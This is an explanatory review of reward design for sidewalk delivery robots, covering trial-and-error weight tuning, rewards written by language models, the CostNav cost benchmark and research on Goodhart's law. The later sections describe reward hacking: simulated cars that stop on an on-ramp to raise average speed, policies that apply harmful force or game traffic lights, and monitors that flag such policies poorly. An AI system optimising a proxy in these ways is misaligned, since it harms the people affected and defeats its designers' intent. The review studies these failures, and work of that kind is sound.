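Tuning can also produce weights that suit one training setup and fail in another. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tests this on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score is the number of time steps it spends not hungry, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A reward function for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

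Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' scores. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and ranked them again. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. One reward function led to 232,055 time steps without hunger under one algorithm and 107 under another.

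They also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for this task. The available algorithms could learn from the plain score, but 97% of participants added shaping anyway. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the submitted reward failed at the task in at least some layouts. One participant gave 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, so when the food was far from the water, the best policy was to stay hungry.

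The main cause was that 83% of participants rated situations one at a time, from worst to best, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over a run. A designer who gives a delivery robot a small reward at every step for being close to the customer's door makes the same mistake.

Of 22 participants in Booth and colleagues' study who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Counting this as overfitting is a broad use of the term, and the study used only one toy task. Still, the result suggests that a collision weight chosen by trial and error may depend more on a learning rate than on anyone's view of how bad a collision is. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% said they had used trial and error for their latest reward.

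### Checking weights against human judgments

Designers can also test weights before training anything. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduces a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of runs, or pairs of policies, and says which is better. The software calculates which one has the higher return under the proposed reward. If there are no ties,

score = (agreements − disagreements) ÷ number of pairs

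The paper's driving example gives a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, which is better than parking. Suppose someone would rather park than accept that risk, but otherwise agrees with the reward. The safe trip, parking, the crash and the risky policy make six pairs, with five agreements and one disagreement, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The disagreement arises because driving has a higher expected return than parking once the chance of a safe trip exceeds 83%, but this person requires more than 90%. Comparing only guaranteed outcomes would not have revealed it.

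In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the score on 11 practitioners who had to set eight weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them saw an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips and the returns their weights gave to each clip. Six also saw the alignment score. The rewards these six designed led to landings on the pad in 63% of trials, compared with 20% for the other five. With so few people, the size of the difference is uncertain. The score saved little work, since participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

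Muslimani and colleagues also trained a model to learn the reward from people's comparisons, which removes the manual tuning. In three simulated control tasks, it matched or beat the usual way of learning from preferences. But the comparisons must include the trade-offs that matter. If nobody compares a late delivery with a near miss, the data give no direct evidence of how to weigh one against the other. Knox and colleagues recommend running their checks on learned rewards too.

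### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error in reward design. Typically, the model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as code. The software trains a policy on each, measures the results and sends them back to the model, which revises the best reward. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to robot navigation in *EvoNav*. They evaluated candidate rewards in three stages because full training takes a lot of computation. The resulting policies navigated better than those trained on hand-designed rewards.

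*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods on simulated robots and tested 30 variations in their design. Only four clearly helped, including keeping the best version of a policy from training and summarizing the feedback for the model. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights.

A language model designing a reward can overlook one weight while it fixes another, as human designers do. In *Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance* (2025), a language model designed a reward for a group of robots that had to stay in formation. After feedback on its early attempts, it put much more weight on avoiding obstacles and added a penalty for approaching them. The robots avoided obstacles much better, but the model had overlooked the weight on keeping formation.

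An automated search for a reward also doesn't account for anything its measure of success leaves out. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, one policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch but once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Nine of 67 policies for humanoid robots earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Both raters were researchers on the project, though the force measurement doesn't depend on their opinion. For a delivery robot, a search that keeps whichever reward produces the most arrivals could select a very small collision penalty, as long as collisions don't prevent the robot from arriving.

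### Leaving the weights open

Multi-objective reinforcement learning avoids fixing the weights before training. It keeps a separate reward for each objective, such as speed, energy and distance from people, and learns policies for many weightings. The useful policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

In a made-up example, one policy delivers in 8 minutes and has one collision per 1,000 trips, while a more careful one takes 10 minutes and has one per 5,000. Over 5,000 trips, the careful policy prevents four collisions and adds 10,000 minutes. Choosing the faster policy therefore means valuing a prevented collision at less than 2,500 minutes of delivery time. The operator still has to decide whether preventing a collision is worth that much time.

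Many recent systems train a single policy that takes the weights as an extra input, so an operator can change them without retraining. *PROMO* (2026) does this for a four-legged robot, with weights for following commands, stability and efficiency. Adjustable weights can be useful when conditions change. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that should move fast when it has plenty of energy and carefully when it is running low.

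Users or software can set the weights instead of an engineer. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), people tell the robot in ordinary language how to behave, and the software turns this into weights for speed, efficiency and distance from people and objects. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the weights adjust automatically while a legged robot carries a loose load that it cannot observe directly.

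A delivery company that uses adjustable weights has to decide who may change them. A customer might reasonably ask for a gentler ride, but a dispatcher with a backlog of orders should not be able to lower the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. Knox and colleagues point out that most of their checks apply equally to weights chosen after training. The company then needs to recalculate the indifference point whenever the weights change.

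## Measuring profit per delivery with CostNav

The weights in a navigation reward imply prices for things like collisions and energy, but few designers have checked those prices against a company's accounts. Kim and colleagues started from the accounts when they built CostNav, a simulated delivery benchmark that they released in November 2025 and revised during 2026. In the latest version, seven navigation methods each attempt 100 deliveries of popcorn, and all seven lose money when a cost model converts the results into dollars.

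### How a run becomes a profit or a loss

Each run ends in one of four ways. The robot arrives before the deadline with its cargo intact, arrives with the cargo spoiled, runs out of time, or has an assistance event. The simulator records an assistance event when the robot tips over or when its collisions add up to more than a limit that depends on the robot's momentum at top speed. Kim and colleagues scale the deadline down from one hour for a 6 km trip to four minutes for 400 m, the longest trip on their map.

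Only the first outcome earns money. The fee is $3.49, the price that students pay for robot delivery at the University of South Carolina:

revenue per run = $3.49 × on-time delivery rate

There are five operating costs, all averaged over the 100 runs:

- electricity = price per kWh × (average power ÷ 0.73) × running time in hours, where 0.73 allows for losses between the socket and the wheels
- repairs = (robot price ÷ lifetime runs) × yearly repair rate × (assistance rate ÷ 0.002), where 0.002 is the rate on real streets
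- refunds = $31.93 × share of runs with spoiled food + $3.49 × share that ended late or in an assistance event
- injuries = 0.011 × the sum, over levels of injury, of the chance of that level × its cost
- property = the sum, over types of object, of the number hit per run × the price of one

The factor of 0.011 in the injury formula is the robot's weight divided by a car's. The chance of each level of injury depends on Δv (delta-v), the change in speed during an impact. Property damage is counted only for impacts above 100 newton-seconds, the impulse needed to stop a 50 kg robot moving at 2 m/s.

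CANVAS, the method with the most on-time deliveries, delivers on time in 70% of runs, which brings in $2.44 per run. Its costs per run are $3.89 for refunds, $6.58 for repairs, $6.00 for property, $14.38 for injuries and $0.0002 for electricity. The contribution margin is therefore $2.44 − $30.85, or about −$28.40 per run.

The break-even point is the number of runs needed to recover the purchase cost:

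break-even point = purchase cost ÷ contribution margin per run

The purchase cost for CANVAS is $12,166, made up of $8,000 for the robot, $2,000 for precise satellite positioning and $2,166 in wages for people who drove the robot by remote control to collect training data. If every run succeeded and the only cost was electricity, the margin would be almost $3.49 per run and the robot would pay for itself in about 3,500 runs, or 139 days at the assumed 25 runs a day. If the margin is negative, the robot never breaks even, because every run adds to the loss.

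The model assumes that a robot lasts two years, or 18,250 runs, so CANVAS would need a margin of at least 67 cents per run to break even in that time. That figure is a little too high for a company with many robots, because the formula assigns the whole cost of data collection to one robot.

### What each event costs

The tables used for the formulas give a price for each kind of event. The last column shows how many on-time deliveries would earn enough in fees to cover that price.

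| Event | Cost | On-time deliveries needed to cover it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity for one run | $0.0002 | almost none |
| Late run | $3.49 | 1 |
| Spoiled meal | $31.93 | 9 |
| Assistance event ($32.88 for repairs, $3.49 refund) | $36.37 | 10 |
| Damaged mailbox or trash bin | $50 | 14 |
| Damaged bollard | $65 | 19 |
| Minor injury to a pedestrian | $94 | 27 |
| Broken window in a building | $300 | 86 |
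| Moderate injury | about $670 | 191 |
| Serious injury | about $2,880 | 825 |

Adding up these prices, and counting the fee lost whenever a run fails, gives the whole model in one line:

margin = 3.49 − 35.42 × spoiled − 39.86 × assistance − 6.98 × late − property − injuries

where "spoiled", "assistance" and "late" are shares of runs, and electricity is too small to matter. With no other failures, the fee covers spoiled meals on up to 9.8% of runs or assistance events on up to 8.8%. CANVAS has 10% and 20%.

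Like the weights in RUMOR's reward, these prices determine how much one outcome counts against another, but they come from receipts and public records. They can still look strange together, since a broken window costs the operator three times as much as a minor injury. This is because Kim and colleagues multiply injury costs by 0.011 but count the full cost of the glass.

In the simulation, one spoiled meal costs as much as the electricity for about 160,000 runs. The true ratio is smaller because the simulation counts only the power needed to overcome rolling resistance, about 20 W for CANVAS, and leaves out the computer and sensors. Kim and colleagues measured an average battery draw of 138 W on a real Segway E1 during ten minutes of driving by remote control, which raises the electricity cost to $0.0015 per run. This figure still excludes the powerful laptop, connected to the robot by cable,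 that ran CANVAS in their street tests.

The runs are also short, averaging under two minutes for CANVAS. CostNav's *Cost Model*, the project's documentation, instead uses the 22 minutes of a typical commercial delivery, which gives an electricity cost of $0.0027 at the simulated power. At the measured 138 W, the same delivery would use about 2 cents of electricity. A spoiled meal would then cost as much as the electricity for about 1,700 deliveries, so an energy penalty large enough to make the robot spill more food would still lose money.

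The model leaves out two other costs of using the battery: wear and charging time. If a replacement battery cost $500 and lasted 1,000 charges (made-up but plausible figures), each charge would add 50 cents of wear to about 30 cents of electricity. The E1's battery holds 1,004 Wh and takes five hours to charge, so at 138 W the robot can drive for about seven hours before it has to recharge or swap batteries. An operator would need to buy spare batteries or give up some deliveries. Saving energy may therefore be worth more than the price of the electricity, though still little compared with the cost of a spilled dinner.

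### Seven methods, seven losses

Two of the methods use Nav2, an open-source planner that follows hand-written rules, with a stored map and a laser scanner. One finds its position by matching laser scans to the map (AMCL), and the other uses GPS alone. The other five are neural networks that imitate human drivers. Kim and colleagues trained all five further on 41 hours of driving in their simulator.

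| Method | On time | Spoiled | Late | Assistance event | Margin per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CANVAS | 70% | 10% | 0% | 20% | −$28.40 |
| Nav2 with GPS | 46% | 29% | 3% | 22% | −$37.34 |
| Nav2 with AMCL | 43% | 12% | 12% | 33% | −$44.07 |
| ViNT | 10% | 0% | 54% | 36% | −$50.52 |
| NoMaD | 1% | 0% | 78% | 21% | −$32.08 |
| GNM | 0% | 0% | 84% | 16% | −$24.04 |
| NavDP | 0% | 0% | 91% | 9% | −$15.75 |

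Nav2 with GPS shows why arrival rate is a poor proxy for profit. It reaches the customer in 75% of runs, five percentage points behind CANVAS, but in 29% of runs the food is ruined on arrival. Kim and colleagues tuned Nav2 to keep moving forward so that it would meet the deadline, so it swerves when it encounters a pedestrian instead of slowing down, and the popcorn it is carrying spills. Refunds cost $10.13 per run, more than six times what it earns.

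CANVAS follows a route sketched on an overhead view of the area and steers by camera. The people who recorded its training data were told to drive smoothly so that the food would not spill. Kim and colleagues attribute its low rate of spoiled meals, at nearly the same speed as Nav2, to this instruction. Several of them had also developed CANVAS, and the team modified it for this benchmark, so it may have been tuned more carefully than the other methods. They acknowledge that further work on those methods could improve their results.

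GNM, ViNT and NoMaD follow a series of photographs taken along the route. If the robot leaves the route to avoid someone, its camera view no longer resembles any of the photographs, and it gets lost. NavDP has only a picture of the destination and its position.

A company comparing these methods by margin alone would choose NavDP, which loses the least money because it barely moves. It covers 11 m per run on average, at 0.07 m/s, and never completes a delivery. GNM also completes no deliveries and still loses less than CANVAS. Under the same formulas, a robot that never left the depot would lose only the $3.49 refund.

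The purchase price makes little difference to the ranking. CANVAS doesn't need the $3,000 laser scanner that Nav2 needs, and it also loses $8.94 less per run than Nav2 with GPS. At 25 runs a day, that $8.94 difference adds up to the price of a scanner about every two weeks.

### The first version and later changes

The latest results include no policy trained by reinforcement learning. The first version, from November 2025, tested one trained with PPO, the batch method described earlier. That policy delivered on time in 43% of runs, collided in 54%, and lost $30.01 per run. Its trips were only 20 m long, and the calculation scaled their costs up to a full-length delivery. This scaling multiplies the effect of any error in the 20 m collision rate on the final loss many times.

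That loss is close to the latest figure for CANVAS, but the costs behind the two differ. Nearly all of the PPO policy's operating cost was maintenance after collisions. For CANVAS in the latest version, repairs make up 21% of the operating cost, injuries 47%, property 19% and refunds 13%. The latest calculation also charges for what happened in each run without scaling it up.

CostNav's web page still shows results from between these two versions, with a loss of $22.81 per run for Nav2 with AMCL and $12.87 for Nav2 with GPS. In the latest version those losses are $44.07 and $37.34. The loss for Nav2 with GPS grew by more than $24, far more than the $9 that now separates it from CANVAS. Nav2 lost less with GPS than with AMCL both times, but a company could not have used either set of dollar figures in a budget.

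### Injury costs borrowed from car crashes

Injuries are the largest cost for six of the seven methods, but the estimates of that cost have the weakest evidence. Kim and colleagues take the chance of injury at each impact speed from American data on people inside cars, in crashes where at least one vehicle had to be towed away. A pedestrian has no seat belt, but also isn't in a crash between two cars. The chance that a person in a car is hurt when its speed suddenly changes by 0.4 m/s is therefore weak evidence of the risk to a pedestrian whose leg is struck by a 50 kg robot.

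The adjustment for weight divides the robot's 50 kg by 4,536 kg, the upper limit for a passenger vehicle in the crash data. Ordinary cars weigh less than half that, so using their weight would more than double every injury cost. Injury also doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to weight. Kim and colleagues cite crash tests with robots and personal mobility devices of 60 to 133 kg, which found a low risk at 1.0 to 1.5 m/s and more danger at higher speeds and for vulnerable people.

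The model also understates the cost of an injury once it has happened. The government report behind the cost model puts a minor injury at $8,487, including medical care, lost work and legal costs. If the factor of 0.011 means that a robot is less likely than a car to injure people, it belongs in the average over all collisions. But once a robot has injured someone, the operator or the victim faces the full $8,487, equal to the fees from about 2,400 deliveries. Kim and colleagues still use the reduced figure to calculate how many injuries a service could afford, and conclude that it could afford minor injuries in up to 3.7% of contacts. Using the full cost would lower that limit to about 0.04%. The model includes serious injuries but assigns no cost to severe or fatal ones.

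The injury cost per run is also nearly proportional to average Δv, at $35 to $37 per metre per second for every method. It can therefore reflect little of any difference in how often the methods hit people. This also explains why NavDP, which hardly goes anywhere, still has an injury cost of $9.30 per run. Kim and colleagues have not checked the simulated contact rate against real streets.

CostNav points out that every method would lose money even with no injury costs. The first two columns of figures below confirm this, and the third tests an assumption about refunds.

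| Method | Margin as published | Without injury costs | With undelivered meals also refunded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CANVAS | −$28.40 | −$14.02 | −$34.79 |
| Nav2 with GPS | −$37.34 | −$16.76 | −$45.32 |
| Nav2 with AMCL | −$44.07 | −$14.75 | −$58.44 |
| ViNT | −$50.52 | −$20.63 | −$79.26 |
| NoMaD | −$32.08 | −$22.32 | −$63.69 |
| GNM | −$24.04 | −$12.40 | −$55.97 |
| NavDP | −$15.75 | −$6.45 | −$47.68 |

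Without injury costs, CANVAS's lead over Nav2 with AMCL shrinks from $15.67 to 73 cents. One broken window in 100 runs changes the margin by $3, and CANVAS broke two while Nav2 with AMCL broke none. A gap of 70% to 46% in on-time deliveries over 100 runs each is unlikely to be chance, so the simulations are good evidence that CANVAS delivers more meals on time on this map, but they are much weaker evidence of how much money it would save.

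### Refunds and repairs

CostNav seems to charge a late run twice. The revenue formula already counts the run's revenue as zero, and the refund formula then subtracts $3.49. If the customer paid in advance and got the money back, the company would end up with zero, not −$3.49. The same applies to assistance events. Removing the second charge would improve NavDP's margin by $3.49 and CANVAS's by 70 cents, so it would not make any of the seven methods profitable or change their order.

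The price of the meal matters much more. The operator refunds $31.93 when food arrives spoiled, but only the delivery fee when it doesn't arrive. A robot that has spilled the popcorn therefore costs the company $28.44 less if it times out than if it completes the trip. This refund rule is also why the methods that deliver nothing look so cheap. If the operator had to refund the meal after every late run and assistance event, CANVAS would have the smallest loss and NavDP would fall to third place. Some customers would still eat a late meal, so the right figure probably lies between the published margin and the last column.

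The $31.93 order value comes from a survey of what Americans spend on an average delivery order, minus the delivery fee. A cup of popcorn costs less, and soup might spill more easily. For CANVAS, refunds for spoiled food come to $3.19 per run, more than the $2.44 it earns. With a $5 snack, refunds would fall to 50 cents, but repair costs would still keep the margin well below zero.

The repair formula takes the normal yearly maintenance bill, 15% of the robot's price, and multiplies it by how much more often the robot needs assistance than robots on real streets do. For CANVAS that is 100 times as often. Two details make the resulting $33 per event uncertain:

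- The yearly bill of $1,200 is spread over two years of runs. Dividing it by one year's runs instead would double the repair cost to about $66 per event and lower CANVAS's margin to about −$35.
- Normal maintenance includes worn tires, motors and batteries, which do not multiply by 100 when a robot tips over more often. This makes the formula too harsh.

The model includes no wages for the person who recovers the robot, so the true cost of an assistance event could be higher or lower than $33.

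### Eight deliveries on a real sidewalk

Kim and colleagues also ran CANVAS on a real E1 along an outdoor sidewalk route. The robot completed five of eight deliveries on time. It hit a plant twice, spilling the food once, and ran into a fence once. Kim and colleagues describe the 63% on-time rate as close to the simulated 70% and treat this as support for the simulator.

Eight runs are too few for that, because five successes in eight give a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 91% for the true rate. Despite the match, different things also went wrong in simulation and on the real route. The simulated runs had no plants or fences to hit, and their property costs came from broken windows. On the real route, the robot found its position with a laser scanner, which CANVAS did not have in the simulation. A safety operator stopped the robot before two of the collisions were complete, so Kim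 and colleagues had to estimate how hard the impacts would have been.

The real robot lost $19.65 per run, less than the $28.40 lost in simulation, only because it hit nobody and so had no injury costs. Without injury costs, the simulated loss would be $14.02, which is smaller than the real loss. Pedestrians were present on the route, but eight runs without hitting one are still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 30%.

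The trips were also short, at 116 m on the real route and 90 m in the simulation, yet each successful trip earns the fee for a full delivery. Elsewhere, the cost model assumes a typical distance of 4 km, about 44 times as far as CANVAS travels in an average run. If each 90 m stretch carried an independent 30% risk of failure, almost no 4 km delivery would succeed. The published losses may therefore make the methods look better than they are, even though ordinary sidewalks are probably easier than a map crowded with construction sites and bollards. The benchmark also covers only one robot, one kind of cargo, one map and daylight conditions.

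All seven methods still lose money under these conditions after every correction above, and electricity still matters little compared with spilled food and repairs. The corrections do change the size of each loss, and NavDP does not keep first place under all of them.

### What delivery companies report

Companies run sidewalk robots every day, yet every method in the benchmark loses a lot of money. Much of the difference is that the commercial robots rarely fail. Many of CostNav's figures come from Serve Robotics, which delivers for Uber Eats in Los Angeles. In filings with the American financial regulator, which Kim and colleagues reproduce in part, Serve reported that fewer than 1 in 500 deliveries needed physical assistance as of January 2024. It put the failure rate of human couriers at 5 or more per 1,000 deliveries. Kim and colleagues take Serve's own failure rate to be 0.06%.

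These rates give a very different result in CostNav's formula. Assistance events would cost about 8 cents per delivery, including lost fees, and spoiled meals about 2 cents. That leaves a margin of $3.39 before injuries and property damage, so the cost model itself allows a profit.

Serve's robots also get human help, which CostNav's methods lack. According to the filings, the robots navigate more than 80% of their environment autonomously, and remote workers assist at street crossings and blocked paths. One worker can supervise up to four moving robots. CostNav's documentation lists this ratio and a wage of $24 an hour, but no formula uses either. Together, they imply a labour cost of $6 per robot-hour, or about $2.20 for a 22-minute delivery. Subtracting that from $3.39 leaves $1.19, and buying the robot costs another 44 to 71 cents per delivery. Labour would then be the largest cost of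 a reliable service, and time spent crossing a street or waiting behind a crowd would reduce profit mainly through the supervisor's wages.

Some of the borrowed figures also mean something different in the filings. Kim and colleagues read the 80% as the share of deliveries that need remote help, though no formula uses it. They treat 25 deliveries a day as normal, while Serve describes 20 to 30 as the most a robot working 12 hours could make. A robot with fewer orders would take longer to pay for itself, and its repairs and purchase price would add more to the cost of each delivery.

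The filings don't break down costs per delivery, so they cannot show whether Serve makes money on each trip. Serve says only that it expects its robots to be cheaper than human couriers once it operates at scale. Sacra, a research firm for investors, reports in *Coco* that Coco Robotics, whose robot appeared earlier in the UrbanVerse tests, already earns more per delivery than it spends, with about 1,000 robots worldwide. Merchants load the robots and let them charge on site, which saves the cost of depots, and each supervisor covers several robots. Sacra gives no figures for cost or revenue per delivery and relies partly on what Coco says about itself, so its report is weak evidence of profit, but it is consistent with the calculation above that labour is one of the main costs left to cut.

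*DeliveryBench* (2025) is the simulated benchmark most comparable to CostNav. It scores a vision-language model on the profit it makes as a food courier. According to Kim and colleagues, the simulator's designers set the prices in DeliveryBench. It has no costs for injured pedestrians or damaged property, and does not model the cost of buying and running a robot. An agent can therefore do well by choosing its orders and routes wisely, while CostNav measures what happens on the sidewalk once the order is on board. A real operator needs both, since even a careful robot loses money on badly chosen orders.

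Both benchmarks calculate profit after the robot or agent has acted. CostNav lists as a future enhancement using its cost model as a reward for reinforcement learning, but no version includes a policy trained on profit.

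## Why optimising a proxy can lower the real outcome

A robot that has never trained on profit can still make money, as long as the reward it did train on rises and falls with profit. Suppose a company tests 20 half-trained policies and finds that the ones that reach more customers also lose less money, because skilful policies do better on both measures than clumsy ones. Training then searches a much larger set of policies for the highest arrival rate. Better driving raises that rate, but so does bouncing over curbs to beat the time limit, which can spill hot soup and reduce profit. If none of the 20 policies did that, the company could not have seen the problem in its test results.

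The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give the popular version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In their example, school exam scores usually reflect what students know, but strong pressure to score well can also lead to cheating, which raises scores without adding knowledge.

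### How a proxy can fail

The simplest cause is that the reward leaves out an outcome that matters. If no reward term depends on whether a robot spills the soup it is carrying, and a sharp turn saves two seconds, training favours the sharp turn at every corner. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars on the map of a real city by having them drive among copies of themselves. The cars did worse than an earlier system on two standard tests, partly because the reward gave them no incentive to stop at stop signs and partly because of reward hacking at traffic lights.

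A reward can also include every outcome but weight one of them wrongly. CostNav's figures imply a supervisor's wage of about 10 cents per robot-minute and a refund of $31.93 for a spoiled meal, so one spoiled meal costs the same as about 319 minutes of supervision. If a reward subtracts 1 per minute and 5 per spoiled meal, the robot earns more reward by spoiling a meal to save six minutes, even though this saves about 60 cents in wages and costs $31.93 in refunds. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes simulated highway cars that had too large a reward for speed, accelerated all the time and soon crashed. Since a crash also ended their own reward, poor training may have been as much to blame as the large speed reward.

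A small reward for an intermediate step can outweigh the reward for the final goal if the robot can collect it repeatedly. For example, a robot may earn more by waiting beside its goal than by reaching it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in a simple model where the intermediate step earns one-twentieth of the final reward, the best policy under that reward stays at the intermediate step forever.

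Counting collisions instead of measuring their severity causes a different error. If every contact carries the same penalty, a robot that must choose between brushing two hedges and hitting one pedestrian at full speed gets a higher reward for hitting the pedestrian.

A penalty that grows steadily with time can be a poor substitute for a deadline. Suppose customers get a refund if a trip takes more than 30 minutes, but the reward subtracts a fixed amount per minute. One robot always takes 28 minutes, so it is never late. Another takes 20 minutes on four trips out of five and 45 minutes on the fifth. The second robot averages 25 minutes, so it earns more reward even though it is late on 20% of its trips.

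An error in the simulator can make training produce a bad policy even when the reward is correct. If simulated curbs have no height, the most profitable route may go straight over them, and a real robot that follows it tips over. The racetrack car that learned to zigzag exploited this kind of error.

### The cars that stopped merging

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studies how such failures depend on the agent's ability. In its main example, cars must merge from an on-ramp onto a simulated highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving. The policy controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars and receives the positions and speeds of those cars and of the vehicles just ahead and behind. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration. The proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of all cars, which sounds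 like the same goal.

Small neural networks learned to merge their cars onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average speed, since the highway cars greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, but it made the average commute much longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

Average speed can rise while the average commute gets longer. As a made-up example, suppose 19 cars are on a 5 km stretch of highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 20 travel at 25 m/s and take 200 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 28 m/s, and the average speed, counting the stopped car as zero, rises to 26.6 m/s. Even if the stopped car waits only an hour before driving on, the average commute rises from 200 to about 360 seconds.

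Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies in four simulated settings, increasing network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They used the term "phase transition" for a sudden change in behavior accompanied by a sharp fall in true reward.

| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | – |
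| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic rules | Gives health too little weight | No | – |
| Pandemic rules | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | – |
| Atari game | Penalizes shooting | No | – |
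| Insulin dosing | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues also tried making agents more capable without enlarging the network. When the self-driving cars could choose their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. In the Atari game, the proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight did no harm as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell. A designer who tests a proxy in only one of these ways could miss the problem.

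The sudden falls are especially worrying for an operator that upgrades its robots. A reward that worked for years with a small network could fail with a larger one, and the operator could not have predicted this from the earlier trend. Pan and colleagues also tested software that flags a bad policy by comparing its actions with those of a trusted policy. With the average-speed proxy, three versions rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

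Optimising a proxy can also harm people outside the self-driving cars, and testing only the cars would not reveal this. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that studies rarely examine how reward design affects overall traffic efficiency.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a proxy is safe no matter how training proceeds. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

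proxy return of A < proxy return of B, but true return of A > true return of B

Moving from A to B would look like an improvement and make things worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates hackability with a robot that can clean any of three rooms. In a delivery version of the example, the robot can serve any combination of three equally valuable customers: Ana, Ben and Cleo. A proxy that counts only Ana and Ben is unhackable, because no combination scores higher than another on the proxy while making fewer total deliveries. A proxy that counts only Ana is hackable, because serving Ana alone scores higher than serving both Ben and Cleo but makes fewer deliveries.

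The first proxy is no longer safe if the policy can be random. Suppose one robot serves only Ana, while another always serves Cleo and serves Ana 90% of the time. The first robot has the higher proxy return (1 versus 0.9) but makes fewer deliveries on average (1 versus 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues studied tasks with a finite number of states and actions, and policies that can choose actions at random. They proved that some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return, unless the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Outside those two exceptions, the proxy and true returns increase in different directions, so some change in these frequencies raises one and lowers the other. Such changes exist even among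 policies with nearly the highest proxy return, so considering only those policies does not help.

If the designer considers only a finite list of policies, such as those that never act at random, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. The proof does not guarantee that the proxy the designer chooses will be unhackable.

By this definition, the arrival rate is hackable with respect to profit, and so is nearly any other practical reward. But being hackable does not show how likely or serious the harm is. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". A tiny loss counts the same as a disaster, and training may never find the two policies.

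### What happens to outcomes a proxy omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied proxies that cover only some of the attributes people value. In their model, more of each attribute is always better, but resources are limited, so improving one eventually requires giving up some of another.

The paper's first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could trade some of it for more of an attribute the proxy counts.

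The lowest value might still be tolerable. Their second theorem gives the conditions for serious harm:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states above any given level of value form a compact set.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually brings total value below any given level. The first condition typically holds when returns diminish, so that each extra unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less value than the last.

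Delivery speed may work this way. Suppose each minute cut from a trip saves 10 cents in wages. Cutting the first minute adds 1 cent of expected spillage, but cutting the fifth requires much rougher driving and adds 50 cents. A reward that counts only time does not penalise the robot for speeding up past the point where the added losses exceed the savings. The theorem's unlimited losses do not apply literally here, since a robot cannot spill more than it carries.

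Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that incomplete proxies can help. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant, a suitably chosen proxy rises and falls with the true value. Alternatively, the designer can keep replacing the proxy with one that covers whatever matters most at the time. This works if the robot changes the world slowly between updates and never gives up something valuable without gaining something else. In their model, combining both approaches leads to the best possible state. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot keep a large, unknown set of attributes constant.

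### Stopping before the true reward falls

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often Goodhart's law applies in small simulated tasks, such as moving around a grid. They created each proxy by mixing the true reward with a second, random reward, then varied how strongly the policy optimised the proxy. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Engineers don't choose rewards at random, so this figure doesn't estimate how often hand-written rewards fail.

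They also explain the fall geometrically. In a simplified example, a delivery robot can divide up to 10 units of effort between speed and care. The true reward is speed + 2 × care, and the proxy is 3 × speed + care. Training starts with 2 units of each and moves in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest.

| Stage of training | Speed | Care | Proxy reward | True reward |
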